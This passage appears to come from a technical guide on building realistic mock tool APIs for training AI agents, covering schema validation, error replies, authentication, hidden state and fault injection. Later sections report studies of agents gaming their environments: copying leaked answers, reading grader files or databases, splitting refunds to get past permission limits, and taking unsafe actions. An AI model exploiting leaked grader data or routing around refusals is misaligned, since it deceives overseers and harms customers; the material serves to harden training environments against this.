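    if name not in schemas:                                  # layer 2
        return "unknown_tool", f"No tool is called {name}."
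    problems = Draft202012Validator(schemas[name]).iter_errors(args)
    text = "; ".join(f"{p.json_path}: {p.message}" for p in problems)
    if text:                                                 # layers 3 to 5
        return "invalid_arguments", text
    order = orders.get(args["order_id"])
    if order is None:                                        # layer 6
        return "order_not_found", f"No order has the ID {args['order_id']}."
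    if args["currency"] != order["currency"]:                # layer 7
        return "currency_mismatch", f"currency must be {order['currency']}."
    left = order["paid"] - order["refunded"]
    if args["amount"] > left:                                # layer 8
        return "amount_too_large", f"Only {left} remains to refund."
    return None
```

Layers 6 to 8 need ordinary code because a schema can't look up outside data. *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), a working draft of the standard, requires that validation depend only on the schema and the input.

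The function finishes every check before the mock changes any records. A refused call therefore has no effect, and the agent can safely correct it and try again.

It also reports all schema problems at once. If it reported only the first, an agent that had made three mistakes could need three retries. It includes the path (`$.amount`, for example) because the library's own message, "'4000' is not of type 'integer'", doesn't include the argument's name.

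### Defaults that let bad calls through

A builder can add a validation library and still have a permissive mock, because the defaults in common tools are lenient.

JSON Schema allows extra fields unless the schema forbids them. Fields are also optional unless the schema lists them as required, according to *object*, a page of the JSON Schema reference guide. Even the example `get_weather` schema in the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) has no `additionalProperties` line, so a validator would accept any invented field alongside the location.

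Adding `"additionalProperties": false` causes trouble when schemas are built from parts. Suppose several tools share a small schema that allows only `order_id`, and the refund schema uses the keyword `allOf` to combine it with its own fields, including `amount`. The shared schema rejects every valid refund because `amount` isn't one of its fields. The solution is to remove the restriction from the shared schema and put `"unevaluatedProperties": false` on the combined schema, where it allows fields defined in any of the parts.

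Patterns match anywhere in a string unless the author anchors them. The correct pattern for three-letter currency codes is `^[a-z]{3}$`. The unanchored `[a-z]{3}` also accepts "dollars", which contains three lowercase letters in a row.

Validators often don't enforce the `format` keyword. If the refund tool had an argument `receipt_email` with `"format": "email"`, many validators would accept "the customer's usual address". The published validation rules, JSON Schema (2022), treat `format` primarily as an annotation (information about the data) and make checking it optional. In the working draft, Dusseault and colleagues require validators to leave format checking off by default. Even with checking switched on, a validator may accept every value. Dusseault and colleagues recommend that applications check such values themselves.

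JSON Schema counts any number without a fractional part as an integer, including `40.00`. An agent that assumes the amount is in dollars could send `amount: 40.00`, pass all eight layers and refund 40 cents instead of $40. In Python, checking `type(amount) is int` would catch this, but a builder should first find out whether the real service rejects such numbers.

Python's JSON parser leaves a gap in layer 1. If a call contains `amount` twice, the parser keeps the second value without raising an error.

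Pydantic, a popular Python library for validating data, is lenient in two ways by default. According to Pydantic's documentation, its normal "lax" mode converts the text '123' to the number 123, while strict mode refuses it. Pydantic also ignores fields that the model doesn't define. One line changes both settings:

```python
from pydantic import BaseModel, ConfigDict

class Refund(BaseModel):
    model_config = ConfigDict(strict=True, extra="forbid")
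    order_id: str
    amount: int
    currency: str
```

Without the `model_config` line, this class would accept `amount="4000"` and `notify=true`, converting the first and dropping the second. Strict mode still makes exceptions for JSON, such as reading dates from text, because JSON has no date type.

### How two simulators order their checks

When a language model simulates the tool, as in the training environment of Lyu and colleagues, designers also have to decide what the environment should check before it responds.

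*SynthTools* (Castellani, Ye and colleagues, 2025) released 73,883 invented tools with a simulator that checks each call in two stages. Ordinary code first checks the tool's name, the required arguments and their types. A language model then checks rules that span several arguments and compares the call with a record of the current state. For instance, it would refuse a call that names two insurance fields to update but supplies only one value. The simulator reports the first problem it finds, with an HTTP status code, and produces a normal reply only if it finds none.

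A second language model judged the simulator's replies on 8 to 10 test calls per tool. The simulator handled 95.9% of schema errors correctly, compared with 83.6% of calls that broke other rules and 82.5% of valid calls. This gap is a good reason to put as many checks as possible in code, although schema errors are also easier to spot.

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *EnvACE*, do without a separate simulator. The model in training writes a tool call, then plays the tool and writes the reply. The prompt for the second role lists three checks, each with its own error code:

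1. The call has the right wrapper and valid JSON (`INVALID_TOOL_CALL_FORMAT`).
2. The tool is on the list of available tools (`TOOL_NOT_AVAILABLE`).
3. The required fields are present, and the types and any fixed lists of values match (`INVALID_PARAMETERS`).

If a call passes the checks, the model reuses the result of a similar earlier call or makes up a plausible one. The prompt doesn't include checks for unknown fields or nonexistent records, so a refund for order A-9999 could succeed even if that order doesn't exist.

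EnvACE also rewards the model for task success in both roles. If an overly generous tool reply helps a rollout succeed, training reinforces the reply along with the call. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way still scored 36.7% on τ²-bench, compared with 31.2% after ordinary GRPO, but the score doesn't measure how often the model accepted a bad call.

When a call has two faults, the order of the checks determines which error the agent sees. Castellani and colleagues compared their simulator with 20 programmed tools from another benchmark, ACEBench, and the results matched on 151 of 161 calls. Most of the mismatches came from differences in the order of checks, such as whether a tool checks the login before or after the arguments. A builder with access to the real service's sandbox can find the correct order by sending it a few calls with two faults each.

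### What to put in an error reply

Documentation rarely describes errors in enough detail for a mock to reproduce them. To measure how much this matters, *MCP-Persona* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared two simulations of 14 tools from Lark, a workplace app for messages and calendars. The first was based on the documentation alone. For the second, the researchers sent the real service valid calls and deliberately broken ones, with wrong types, missing fields, values out of range or contradictory arguments. A language model then wrote code to reproduce the recorded behaviour. The researchers tested both simulations on 50 calls, 25 of which the real service had accepted.

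| | Documentation only | Real replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valid calls accepted | 12 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| Invalid calls refused | 17 of 25 | 24 of 25 |

The documentation-only version also produced generic error templates, while the other version reproduced the service's own error codes and formats. The test covered only fifty calls to one app, but the difference between the two versions was large.

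A useful error reply has a stable code, the name of the argument, the rule it broke and the value received. If the mock imitates a particular company, the code should be that company's own. Stripe's code for a second refund of the same payment, for example, is `charge_already_refunded`. Under the Model Context Protocol, the reply to a refund in the wrong currency could look like this:

```json
{
  "resultType": "complete",
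  "content": [{
    "type": "text",
    "text": "currency_mismatch: currency must be usd, as on the original payment. Received eur."
  }],
  "isError": true
}
```

With "Invalid request" instead, the agent would have to guess which of three arguments was wrong.

The evidence on how much detailed error messages help is mixed. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) summarises earlier experiments. In one, error messages that named the permitted alternatives raised one model's successful repairs from 14 to 36 of 50 tasks. In another, on database queries, raw error messages worked about as well as explanations based on the database's schema. Detail probably helps most when the agent couldn't otherwise find the right value.

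Helpful error messages can make a mock API less realistic. If the mock explains every mistake and the real service returns only "Invalid request", the agent learns to rely on hints it won't get in production. Helpful messages are best placed in the tool's own code, which translates the service's errors for the model. The team can then run the same code in training and in production. If the team doesn't control that code, the mock should copy the real messages, however poor.

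An error reply must also be marked as an error. One of the sample replies in *SynthTools* reads "Error: Invalid regulation ID" but has the status PASS and the code 200, which means success. A harness that counts errors by status would record this call as valid.

### Getting the error to the model

The Model Context Protocol has two ways of reporting a failure, and the choice affects whether the error reaches the model. A protocol error means that something is wrong with the request itself, and the client (the program that connects the model to the tools) may withhold it from the model. According to the documentation for the protocol's TypeScript library, the model never receives a protocol error. A tool execution error is an ordinary result with `isError` set to true, which the client should pass to the model.

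Invalid arguments used to fall into both categories. A Model Context Protocol proposal moved them all to tool execution errors, using the example of a model that tries to book a flight on a past date, and the protocol's November 2025 revision lists them there. In the July 2026 revision, the sample message for such a booking is "Invalid departure date: must be in the future. Current date is 08/08/2025." The message includes the current date, which the model needs to correct the call.

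Failures in layers 3 to 8 therefore belong in results with `isError`. Calls to unknown tools are still protocol errors. If the production client hides protocol errors from the model, the team has to decide what the model sees instead and use the same reply in training.

Even when an error reaches the model, its effect can depend on where it appears in the conversation. Woo and colleagues gave 13 open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, the same error text in different places. In the first experiment, the error appeared in the tool's reply, as it normally does. When it named the value to change, five of six models corrected the call in only 2% to 80% of cases. When the researchers removed the failed call and restated the error in the user's message, the same five almost always acted correctly.

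Removing the failed call made the Llama models much worse at giving up when no retry could fix the error. Llama-3.3-70B correctly gave up 95% of the time in the normal arrangement but only 2% of the time with the call removed. The rate rose to 100% when the failed call was kept and a new user message repeated the error and added a sentence on what to do, such as calling the tool again with the corrected value.

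The researchers then automated this arrangement and tested it on two benchmarks. On ToolMaze, success on tasks with visible errors rose by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for those with 32 to 70 billion. It made no measurable difference on Kraishan's tasks. Most of the ToolMaze gain came from temporary failures, so these results provide little evidence about invalid arguments. Nobody has published the same comparison for leading commercial models.

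Giving correct information about an error may matter more than where that information appears. The automated version had to infer the kind of error from the text, and it gave the right advice for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's visible errors. A program that was given each injected fault did 16.8 and 18.5 points better, even though it put its advice in the tool's reply. The reason for a refused call is always available in a mock's code, so the builder can report it correctly without extra work.

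A mock used for training should put error messages in the same place as the production system does. An agent that has learned to respond to errors in a user message may do worse if the production system returns them in the tool's reply.

### The case for tolerance

The best-known argument against strict checking comes from the early internet. Jon Postel, who edited many of its standards, advised programmers in 1980 to "be conservative in what you do, be liberal in what you accept from others", which became known as the robustness principle. It helped programs by different authors work together when the standards were vague and nobody could fix every faulty sender.

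Martin Thomson and David Schinazi set out the objection in RFC 9413, *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (Internet Architecture Board, 2023). If receivers quietly accept a faulty message, the sender's developers have no reason to fix the fault. Other programs come to depend on it, and anyone who writes a new receiver has to support it. Thomson and Schinazi recommend that developers keep specifications up to date, and that programs fail visibly on unexpected input so that someone notices and fixes the cause.

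Their objection fits agent training well, because the agent is the faulty sender and can still change during training. If a mock repairs a bad call, the agent gets no sign that the call was wrong.

Strict validation suits a finished product less well, because the agent can no longer learn from a rejected call and the customer is waiting. A team can reasonably train on strict tools and ship tolerant ones, as long as the product never guesses at amounts or currencies and logs each repair it makes. The team can then use the log to decide which mistakes to address in the next round of training.

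### When the mock is stricter than the service

If the mock tools used in training are stricter than the production tools, they reject some calls that would work in production. Whether this is harmful depends on whether the agent can get the same result another way.

Suppose the real refund tool accepts both `4000` and `"4000"`, but the mock accepts only the number. The agent learns to send the number, which both tools accept, so the extra strictness causes only a few retries during training.

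Suppose the mock's author wrongly believes that the shop can only refund whole orders. A customer who received one broken cup out of four asks for $10, but the mock rejects the agent's refund call, and no other call can issue the refund. If the grader requires a $10 refund, every rollout fails and the agent learns nothing from the task. If the grader accepts "this can't be done", the agent learns to turn away customers whom the real service would have refunded.

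Closed schemas can cause the same problem. *Additional properties*, documentation from dottxt, a company that makes structured-output tools, recommends forbidding extra fields in most cases but allowing them in objects that need to stay open, such as a metadata object for a vendor's own keys. A mock that rejects every unlisted key inside `metadata` would train the agent not to use that object.

Language models that simulate tools seem especially prone to inventing rules. The documentation-only version of Lark refused 13 of the 25 valid calls, which Wang, Niu and colleagues attribute to constraints the model had made up. In *SynthTools*, 58.3% of the simulator's mistakes were errors returned for valid calls, and only 10% were violations it missed. Castellani and colleagues prefer false refusals to false acceptances, because their pipeline can retry after a false refusal, while a false acceptance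 ends up in the data. That makes sense for building a dataset, but in reinforcement learning a false refusal goes straight to the agent and affects its reward.

To avoid rejecting valid calls, the builder can most simply keep a file of calls that the real service has accepted, including unusual ones like partial refunds and calls with optional fields. The builder runs them all through the mock after every change. If the mock rejects one, either it enforces a rule that the real service doesn't have or its records don't match the state in which the original call succeeded. If the documentation doesn't mention a rule, the builder should leave it out until a test call to the real service confirms it.

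### What constrained decoding can and can't guarantee

Constrained decoding prevents schema errors as the model generates its output. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, selecting each from candidates with different probabilities. A separate program tracks the position in the schema and removes every candidate that would make the output invalid. After `"currency": "`, for instance, it would allow only tokens that begin or continue `usd`, `eur` or `gbp`. According to dottxt's documentation, if the schema forbids extra fields, the model can't add any.

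A finished call will therefore satisfy the schema, which covers layers 1 and 3 to 5, and layer 2 if the program also restricts the tool's name. But the model can reach its length limit halfway through a call, and many implementations support only part of JSON Schema, so a rule like `minimum` may have no effect.

Constrained decoding can't make the values correct. In one *MCP-Persona* task, the agent must schedule a meeting hosted by a colleague named Zhao. The agent has Zhao's phone number, but the calendar tool requires a user ID, which another tool can look up. Weaker models skipped the lookup and entered the phone number as the ID, or made up an ID. A schema that only requires text accepts both. A pattern might exclude phone numbers, but only a check against the records (layer 6) would catch a well-formed invented ID.

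The method can even lead the model to invent argument values. If the customer hasn't given an order number and the model starts a refund call anyway, the schema forces it to put something in `order_id`. The agent therefore must be able to ask the customer instead of making a call.

Constrained decoding also hides mistakes during training, because the agent never sends a call that breaks the schema and so the mock never rejects one. The tendency to make such calls can persist unnoticed, and the mistakes may reappear if the agent later runs in a product without constrained decoding, as the invented fields in Pi's edit tool did when strict mode was off. A team that keeps constrained decoding on during training can log how often it blocks the model's first-choice token, which shows how much the agent still depends on it.

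Some wrong values pass every validation check. If a refund API takes amounts in cents, `amount: 40` is a valid argument, but it refunds 40 cents to a customer who is owed $40. The mock should accept the call, because the real service would. Only a grader that compares the refund with what the customer was owed can catch the mistake.

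## Restoring authentication and hiding internal state

The eight layers of checks cover what a call contains, but not who sent it. An agent may lack permission to make a $40 refund even if the call is otherwise correct. If the mock never checks for permission, the agent can fix the cause of every refusal it meets, such as a wrong currency, and gets no practice with refusals it should accept. Permissive mocks also tend to show the agent data that the real service would hide.

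### "Not logged in" and "not allowed"

Web services have separate status codes for these two refusals. Status 401, misleadingly named "Unauthorized", means the request carried no valid proof of identity. Either the caller never logged in, or its access token, a temporary pass that the service issues at login, has expired. Status 403, "Forbidden", means the service has identified the caller but still refuses the request, often because the account lacks a scope, a named permission such as "may issue refunds".

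After a 401, the agent should normally log in and repeat the call. Repeating the call after a 403 is pointless, and trying to get around the refusal is worse.

| What happens | Reply | What the agent should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The token expires after three of five refunds | 401 | Log in again and continue with the fourth refund |
| The service rejects the login as well | 401 | Stop and report that the credentials don't work |
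| The account can read orders but can't refund them | 403 | Tell the customer that a colleague must approve the refund, and pass the case on |
| The account can refund up to $25 per order, and the customer is owed $40 | 403 | Pass the case on, without trying two refunds of $20 |
| The order belongs to another customer | 403 or 404 | Ask for the right order number and reveal nothing about this order |

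(Some services return 404, "Not Found", in the last case so that the reply doesn't confirm that the order exists.)

In most of Kaynar and colleagues' runs with a denied permission, the agent honestly reported failure. But those agents had no second account to borrow and no smaller refund to try, so the result is little evidence of whether they would have respected a refusal they could get around.

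### Adding access rules to a mock

The basic check takes a few lines:

```python
def check_access(token, scope, sessions, now):
    session = sessions.get(token)
    if session is None or now >= session["expires"]:
        return 401, "invalid_token", "Log in and repeat the call."
    if scope not in session["scopes"]:
        return 403, "missing_scope", f"This account lacks {scope}."
    return None
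```

This check should run before the mock looks up any order. Otherwise, a caller without permission could compare error messages to learn which orders exist. Checks on the refund limit and the order's owner need valid arguments, so they come later. If the real limit applies to each order, the mock has to add up earlier refunds. Otherwise it will allow two $20 refunds on an order with a $25 limit.

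Tokens should expire according to a simulated clock that advances by a fixed amount with each call. With a real clock, a token could expire in a slow rollout but not in a fast one, and GRPO would then compare attempts at two different tasks.

In many products the harness holds the token, attaches it to each call and renews it when necessary, so the model never receives a 401. The mock should handle authentication the same way the team's production system does. But a harness can't grant missing permission, so the model needs practice with 403 responses either way.

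The grader also has to change so that it gives full marks to an agent that reports the refusal and passes the case on, and none to an agent that gets the refund through by another route. Each such task also needs a matching version in which the account has permission, because otherwise an agent could score well by turning every customer away.

### How existing environments handle login

*CUA-GYM* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) deliberately omits sign-in from 94 mock web applications used to train computer-use agents, which work from screenshots and control a mouse and keyboard. The language model that plans each application is told to leave out authentication. In the imitation of Slack, a workplace chat service, a task can require sending a message as a particular user, and switching to that user requires no login. The imitation also has no company-wide admin policies.

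Their reason is that logins, rate limits and changing data on real websites prevent trainers from setting up, inspecting and resetting a task. This is a good reason not to train on real websites, but a mock can still include a login, because trainers can reset the session along with the rest of the mock's data.

Their agents still improved substantially on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop tasks, where the smaller model's success rate rose from 54.5% to 62.1% and the larger one's from 62.2% to 72.6%. On WebArena, a set of websites they hadn't trained on, the smaller model gained 3.7 percentage points and the larger one 2.0. These overall success rates don't show how the agents respond when a service denies them permission, and Wang, Lu and colleagues list authentication among the things their mocks leave out.

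In AppWorld, which Trivedi and colleagues published in 2024, most of the apps' functions, by contrast, require a login. According to *ProST* (2025), AppWorld simulates nine everyday apps, including Gmail, Amazon and Venmo, with 457 functions, about 100 users and 750 tasks. *DAEDALUS* (2026) reproduces a prompt that tells the agent to fetch the user's stored passwords, pick the one for the app it needs, log in, and pass the access token explicitly with every later protected call. An agent that forgets the token has to notice and correct the mistake.

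That gives agents good practice with 401 errors. According to *CLAWSBENCH* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026), AppWorld offers less practice with finer permissions because it leaves out features such as access rules for individual chat channels and file permissions inherited from a folder. The paper's own benchmark imitates Gmail, Slack, and Google's Calendar, Docs and Drive, and includes inherited file permissions.

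Of its 44 tasks, 24 test whether agents avoid harmful actions, such as giving an outsider edit access to a confidential file. An agent that does nothing scores 0 on these tasks, and one that does harm can score as low as −1. With full instructions, agents took unsafe actions in 7% to 33% of the safety trials, depending on the model and harness. The service wouldn't have blocked these actions with a 403 if the user's account had permission to take them. So an agent has to learn restraint both when the service rejects an action and when it would allow an action the user doesn't want.

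### Does leaving out authentication matter?

In *ClawEnvKit*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that leaving logins and keys out of mock services doesn't affect the "core tool-use capabilities" that their benchmark tests. They built the benchmark's 1,040 tasks with a system that automatically generates test environments for agents like OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. They reason that an agent's skills lie in choosing tools, filling in arguments, recovering from errors and coordinating several steps. The interface determines whether an agent needs these skills, and their mocks have the same interface as the real services.

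The claim about identical interfaces is doubtful. When a task needs a service the library lacks, the system prompts a language model for a "simplified" server with four to seven endpoints (addresses that accept calls). For comparison, Li, Choe and colleagues count 67 methods in the real Gmail interface and imitate 62 of them.

The benchmark lists error recovery as a core skill, but its mocks inject only rate-limit errors, server errors and delays, all of which call for waiting or retrying. They do not inject permission denials, which are also part of the interface. The benchmark counts an error as recovered if the same action succeeds within the next five logged calls. This measures persistence, so an agent that rightly stopped after a 403 (permission denied) would count as having failed to recover.

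Li, Li and colleagues offer two further pieces of evidence, but neither bears on authentication. They inspected 52 runs in which an agent made at least ten calls and still scored below 0.4, and found no case where the grader had penalized a valid solution. This is evidence that the grader is fair, but not that the mocks are realistic. They also report that the full benchmark and a smaller version give scores within 2% of each other for every model and harness, but their own table lists one model at 43.6 on the full version and 51.4 on the small one. Even perfect agreement would not show that the mocks are realistic, because both versions use the same kind of mock.

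The same paper makes the opposing case in its limitations section. It lists authentication flows among the features its mocks lack and warns that an agent that has learned to exploit predictable replies may fail on real services.

The argument holds for the mechanics of login, because a harness can attach a key, and an agent that fills in a refund correctly without a key will also do so with one. That reasoning doesn't extend to permissions, because deciding what to do after a refusal is a separate skill. The benchmark tests a related skill by scoring any agent zero if it takes a forbidden action, such as deleting a task during a review. In training, that penalty could teach an agent not to attempt the action, but not how to respond after a service denies a request.

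### How internal state leaks

A mock usually keeps its records, its settings and sometimes the expected answers close together, and they can reach the agent by several routes.

The most common is a reply that contains a whole record. Li, Choe and colleagues measured this by recording 169 calls and replies from real accounts and comparing their mocks' replies with them, field by field. They found 11 recurring kinds of bug, listed here from most to least frequent:

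1. After a change, the mock returns the full record, while the real service returns only a few fields.
2. The mock returns a missing value as `null`, while the real service leaves the field out.
3. The mock ignores the way fields vary with the format the caller requests.
4. Empty lists have a different form, such as `{}` in one and `{"items": []}` in the other.
5. The mock returns fields that still have their default values, while the real service omits them.
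6. Lists show every item in full detail.
7. The mock ignores differences between subtypes, such as Gmail's built-in labels and the user's own.
8. Items that every real account contains are missing.
9. The mock flattens nested data or omits its inner fields.
10. A change has the wrong side effects.
11. The mock stores a fixed value where the real service calculates one.

They fixed all 11 bugs before testing any agents. Three of the bugs give the agent too much information: full records after a change, default fields and over-detailed lists. The most frequent bug, returning the full record after a change, is also the easiest to write, since `return order` is shorter than code that picks out the right fields. It also gives the agent another reason not to check its work, because the agent gets the updated record without looking it up.

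A mock API that returns whole records also returns any hidden flags stored in them. Suppose a builder adds a field `refund_ok` to each order so that the grader knows which refunds the shop's policy allows. If the order lookup returns that field, the agent no longer needs to read the policy.

Error messages can also reveal answers. If a customer should get $10 (1000 cents) for one broken cup out of four, "Only 4000 remains to refund" is fine, because the real service could also report that fact about the order. "Expected 1000" reveals the amount the grader checks for. Such messages can appear when the mock and the grader share code.

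Debugging endpoints let the trainer inspect or reset the mock, and an agent may be able to reach them too. In *CUA-GYM*, each application has endpoints at its own web address that show its state, list what has changed since the start, and overwrite its data. In *ClawEnvKit*, the log of calls and the task file, which includes the scoring rules, are inside the agent's container. The task file is read-only, which stops an agent from editing the rules but not from reading them. Moving the endpoints, log, and task file outside the agent's environment, or protecting them with a password that only the trainer's program has, would keep the agent from reaching them.

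Finally, the agent may be able to open the mock's database directly. Li, Choe and colleagues saw agents look for the database, try to read it, find that they lacked access, and return to the normal interface. None succeeded in 7,224 trials, because the agent's account couldn't open the database files and the usual program for reading them wasn't installed. The agents that tried still completed their tasks, with scores of 0.9 to 1.0, so they seem to have been looking for a quicker method rather than trying to cheat.

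### What agents do with leaked information

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often agents take such shortcuts when an honest solution is available. The tasks involved cleaning data, searching logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing files. Agents could skip required steps, infer answers from metadata near the task, or tamper with the code that measured their work. The prompt didn't mention monitoring or cheating.

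Across 13 models, the share of runs in which the model took a shortcut ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. All 13 models date from 2024 or 2025, so the rates don't describe current models. Leaked information accounted for 24% of the shortcuts. In one case, a model found precomputed answers beside its input and copied them in two tool calls, while solving the task honestly takes about eight. The answers were correct, so the success rate alone would not have revealed the leak.

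Thaman then tightened the environment in four ways. Each reduced shortcuts when applied alone, and together they worked much better:

| Environment | Runs with a shortcut | Relative reduction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 6.5% | |
| Random file names or markers for each task | 5.2% | 20.0% |
| Checks on each step | 4.4% | 32.3% |
| Agent sees only the files it needs | 4.1% | 36.9% |
| Grader outside the sandbox, with strict parsing and protected files | 3.8% | 41.5% |
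| All four | 0.8% | 87.7% |

Task success hardly changed, at 83.2% before and 82.8% after. The models had evidently not needed the shortcuts. (The 13 published rates average 4.6% rather than 6.5%, so the two sets of figures probably cover different mixes of tasks. The reduction is too large for this to matter much.)

When the tasks were made harder and the same shortcuts were available, the rate of shortcut use rose for all 13 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 0% to 1.8%, though an increase that small isn't significant on its own. Agents that ignore a leak on easy tasks may therefore exploit it on harder ones.

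The other result comes from two models built on the same base model. DeepSeek-V3 took shortcuts in 0.6% of runs, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, took them in 13.9%. Because all of the training after the base model differed, Thaman treats this as an association, not proof that reinforcement learning caused the higher rate.

The advantage formula shows how training could produce such a habit. Suppose three of eight rollouts rely on the leaked `refund_ok` field, and all three succeed. The other five work through the refund policy, and three of them succeed. The average advantage is +0.58 for the first group and −0.35 for the second, so training would make the agent rely more on a field that doesn't exist in production.

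Most of Thaman's leaks were files that an agent had to open. An agent receives an extra field in a tool reply without searching for it and cannot know that the real service would have left it out, so using the field is hardly misconduct.

### Deciding what the agent may see

The aim is to match what the agent will see in production, not to hide as much as possible. For each tool, the builder can work through these steps:

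1. Make the same call to the real service's sandbox, using an account with the permissions the agent will have. An administrator's key may return more.
2. List the fields in the reply, and remove any that the production harness filters out before the model sees them. The mock should return only the fields on this list.
3. For every other field in the mock's record, find out whether the agent could get it from a different tool. If so, return it there.
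4. Move anything that exists only for the grader to a separate store outside the agent's environment.
5. Repeat the process for error replies.

If there is no real service to call, the builder can assign tools by role. In *ARE* (2025), a platform for simulating apps, each tool belongs to the agent, the user or the environment, and the agent doesn't get some of the user's more sensitive tools.

Here is the refund stub's reply again, with an order number and the `refund_ok` flag added:

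```json
{
  "status": "success",
  "order": {
    "order_id": "A-1001",
    "total": 4000,
    "card_number": "4242424242424242",
    "fraud_score": 12,
    "refund_ok": true
  }
}
```

The steps could lead to these decisions:

| Field | Who needs it | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `status` | The agent | Keep, but return the refund's real status |
| `order_id` | The agent | Keep |
| `total` | The agent, before it decides on a refund | Move to the order lookup |
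| `card_number` | The payment company | Remove |
| `fraud_score` | The shop's fraud team | Remove |
| `refund_ok` | The grader | Move to the grader's store |

With the refund's own identifier, amount and currency added, the new reply is:

```json
{
  "refund_id": "R-501",
  "order_id": "A-1001",
  "amount": 4000,
  "currency": "usd",
  "status": "pending"
}
```

The code should name the fields to return, not the fields to remove:

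```python
REFUND_FIELDS = ("refund_id", "order_id", "amount", "currency", "status")

def refund_reply(record):
    return {f: record[f] for f in REFUND_FIELDS if f in record}
```

If somebody later adds a field to the record, it stays hidden until they add it to the list as well.

A simple test can catch many remaining leaks. The builder puts a unique string, such as `LEAK-7f3a`, in every hidden text field and in the grader's files, then runs a large set of valid and invalid calls and searches every reply for the string. Running the same search from inside the agent's container, with the agent's own account, covers files and debugging endpoints. The test can't find leaks that paraphrase the hidden data, such as an error message that gives the expected amount, but reading transcripts can help find them. Among models that showed their reasoning, Thaman found an explicit justification in 72%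 of the runs with a shortcut, and the justification often presented the shortcut as ordinary efficiency.

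## Choosing which faults to model and how often

Real services sometimes fail on valid, authorized calls. A mock with strict validation and access rules rejects every bad call, but it doesn't reproduce these failures. To add them, a builder needs a fault model, which lists the ways the mock can fail and how often each one happens.

### Four questions about a fault

Gupta (2026), in *ReliabilityBench*, describes a fault by its probability, its effect on the tool's reply, and whether a retry can succeed. That is enough for a tool that only reads data. For a tool that moves money, it leaves out whether the money moved. A fuller description answers four questions:

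1. What fails? It could be the connection, the server, the login or the data.
2. Is the fault explicit or silent?
3. How long does the fault last? Besides transient and persistent faults, there are intermittent ones, which come and go, so a retry may work and the call after it may fail again.
4. Did the operation take effect? The answer can be fully, partly, not at all, or not yet.

The table applies these questions to common faults. Several rows follow *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026), which introduces LIMBO, a sandbox of six simulated services with twelve kinds of fault.

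| Fault | Error visible? | Usual duration | Did a write take effect? | Sensible next step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Timeout | Yes | Transient | Unknown | Find out, or repeat with the same idempotency key |
| Rate limit (429) with a waiting time | Yes | Until the stated time | No | Wait, then repeat |
| Service unavailable (503) | Yes | Transient or intermittent | Usually not | Wait and repeat, but stop after a few attempts |
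| Internal server error (500) | Yes | Varies | Unknown | As for a timeout |
| Expired login (401) | Yes | Until the agent logs in | No | Log in and repeat |
| Changed schema (400) | Yes | Persistent | No | Correct the arguments |
| Truncated data | No | Either | Reads only | Count the records, or ask for the next page |
| Stale data | No | Until the copy catches up | Reads only | Wait and read again |

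Simulating some of these faults takes more than returning an error code. After a rate limit error, the mock should keep refusing calls until its simulated clock reaches the stated time. If any retry clears the limit, the agent learns to ignore the waiting time. The agent also needs a way to wait, such as LIMBO's `wait` tool, which moves the clock forward. Gupta distinguishes this kind of limit from a hard one, such as a suspended account, which waiting won't lift.

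To model a changed schema, the mock could start to require `amount_minor` while the agent's copy of the schema still lists `amount`. This is a fair test only if the agent can discover the new name, for example from the error message. To model stale data, the mock can timestamp every change and hide recent ones from its read tools. In LIMBO, the ticket search and the sent-mail folder lag by 120 seconds, and the tool descriptions mention the delay.

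Some errors have no single right response. Woo and colleagues include missing files and failed commands in this group, because the agent might need to try another path, run another command, or just report the problem. A grader should judge the outcome of such a task rather than require a particular next call.

The builder also has to decide where to inject the faults. Many production harnesses retry a failed call automatically, so a brief outage never reaches the model. If the mock produces faults underneath the same harness, the model receives the same responses as it would in production. This also exposes any problems the harness itself causes. In LIMBO, automatic retries reduced the share of episodes in which every required action happened exactly once from 72% to 50%.

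### How a $10 refund gets paid twice

A customer paid $40 for four cups, and one arrived broken, so the shop owes $10. The agent calls `refund_order("A-1001", 1000, "usd")`. The payment service pays the $10, but the connection breaks before its reply arrives. The agent sees "Request timed out" and sends the same call again. The order still has $30 left to refund, so the second call passes all eight layers of checks and the service pays another $10.

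A refund of the full $40 would have been safe, because the service would refuse the second call. (The refusal would look like a failure, although it means the first call worked.) A builder who tests only full refunds will therefore miss the problem.

The agent can't tell from a timeout what happened to the first request. The service may never have carried it out, may have finished it, or may still be working on it. The table shows how many $10 refunds the customer ends up with in each case.

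| Agent's next step | Never carried out | Finished, reply lost | Still in progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Send the call again | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Check for a refund, and send again if there is none | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Send again with the original idempotency key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Send again with a new key | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Give up | 0 | 1 | 1 |

*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) scores an agent's decision by replaying it against several hidden outcomes like these. It counts a retry as justified only if the service guarantees that repeating a request with the same key won't repeat the effect, or if the agent has proof that the first attempt ended without an effect and can't take effect later. Retrying without either counts as a mistake, even if the agent happens to get the right result.

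### Checking first, or sending a key

Checking for the refund before retrying is called a read-back. It works if the first request has finished and the list of refunds is up to date. In LIMBO, leading models told to do everything exactly once checked first when only the reply was lost, and created duplicates in 0.5% of episodes, but that rate was 56% when the original request was still in progress.

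Li proves that no amount of checking can solve this second case unless the service limits how long a request can take. Suppose the first request will never go through. An agent that always finishes its task must eventually send the refund again, say within 10 minutes. Now suppose the request is only slow and will go through after 11 minutes. The agent sees the same thing for the first 10 minutes, so it sends the refund again. The slow request then goes through as well, and the customer gets $20.

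If the service guarantees that every request finishes within, say, two minutes, the agent can wait that long, plus any delay in the list, and then check. Li says few services document such a limit.

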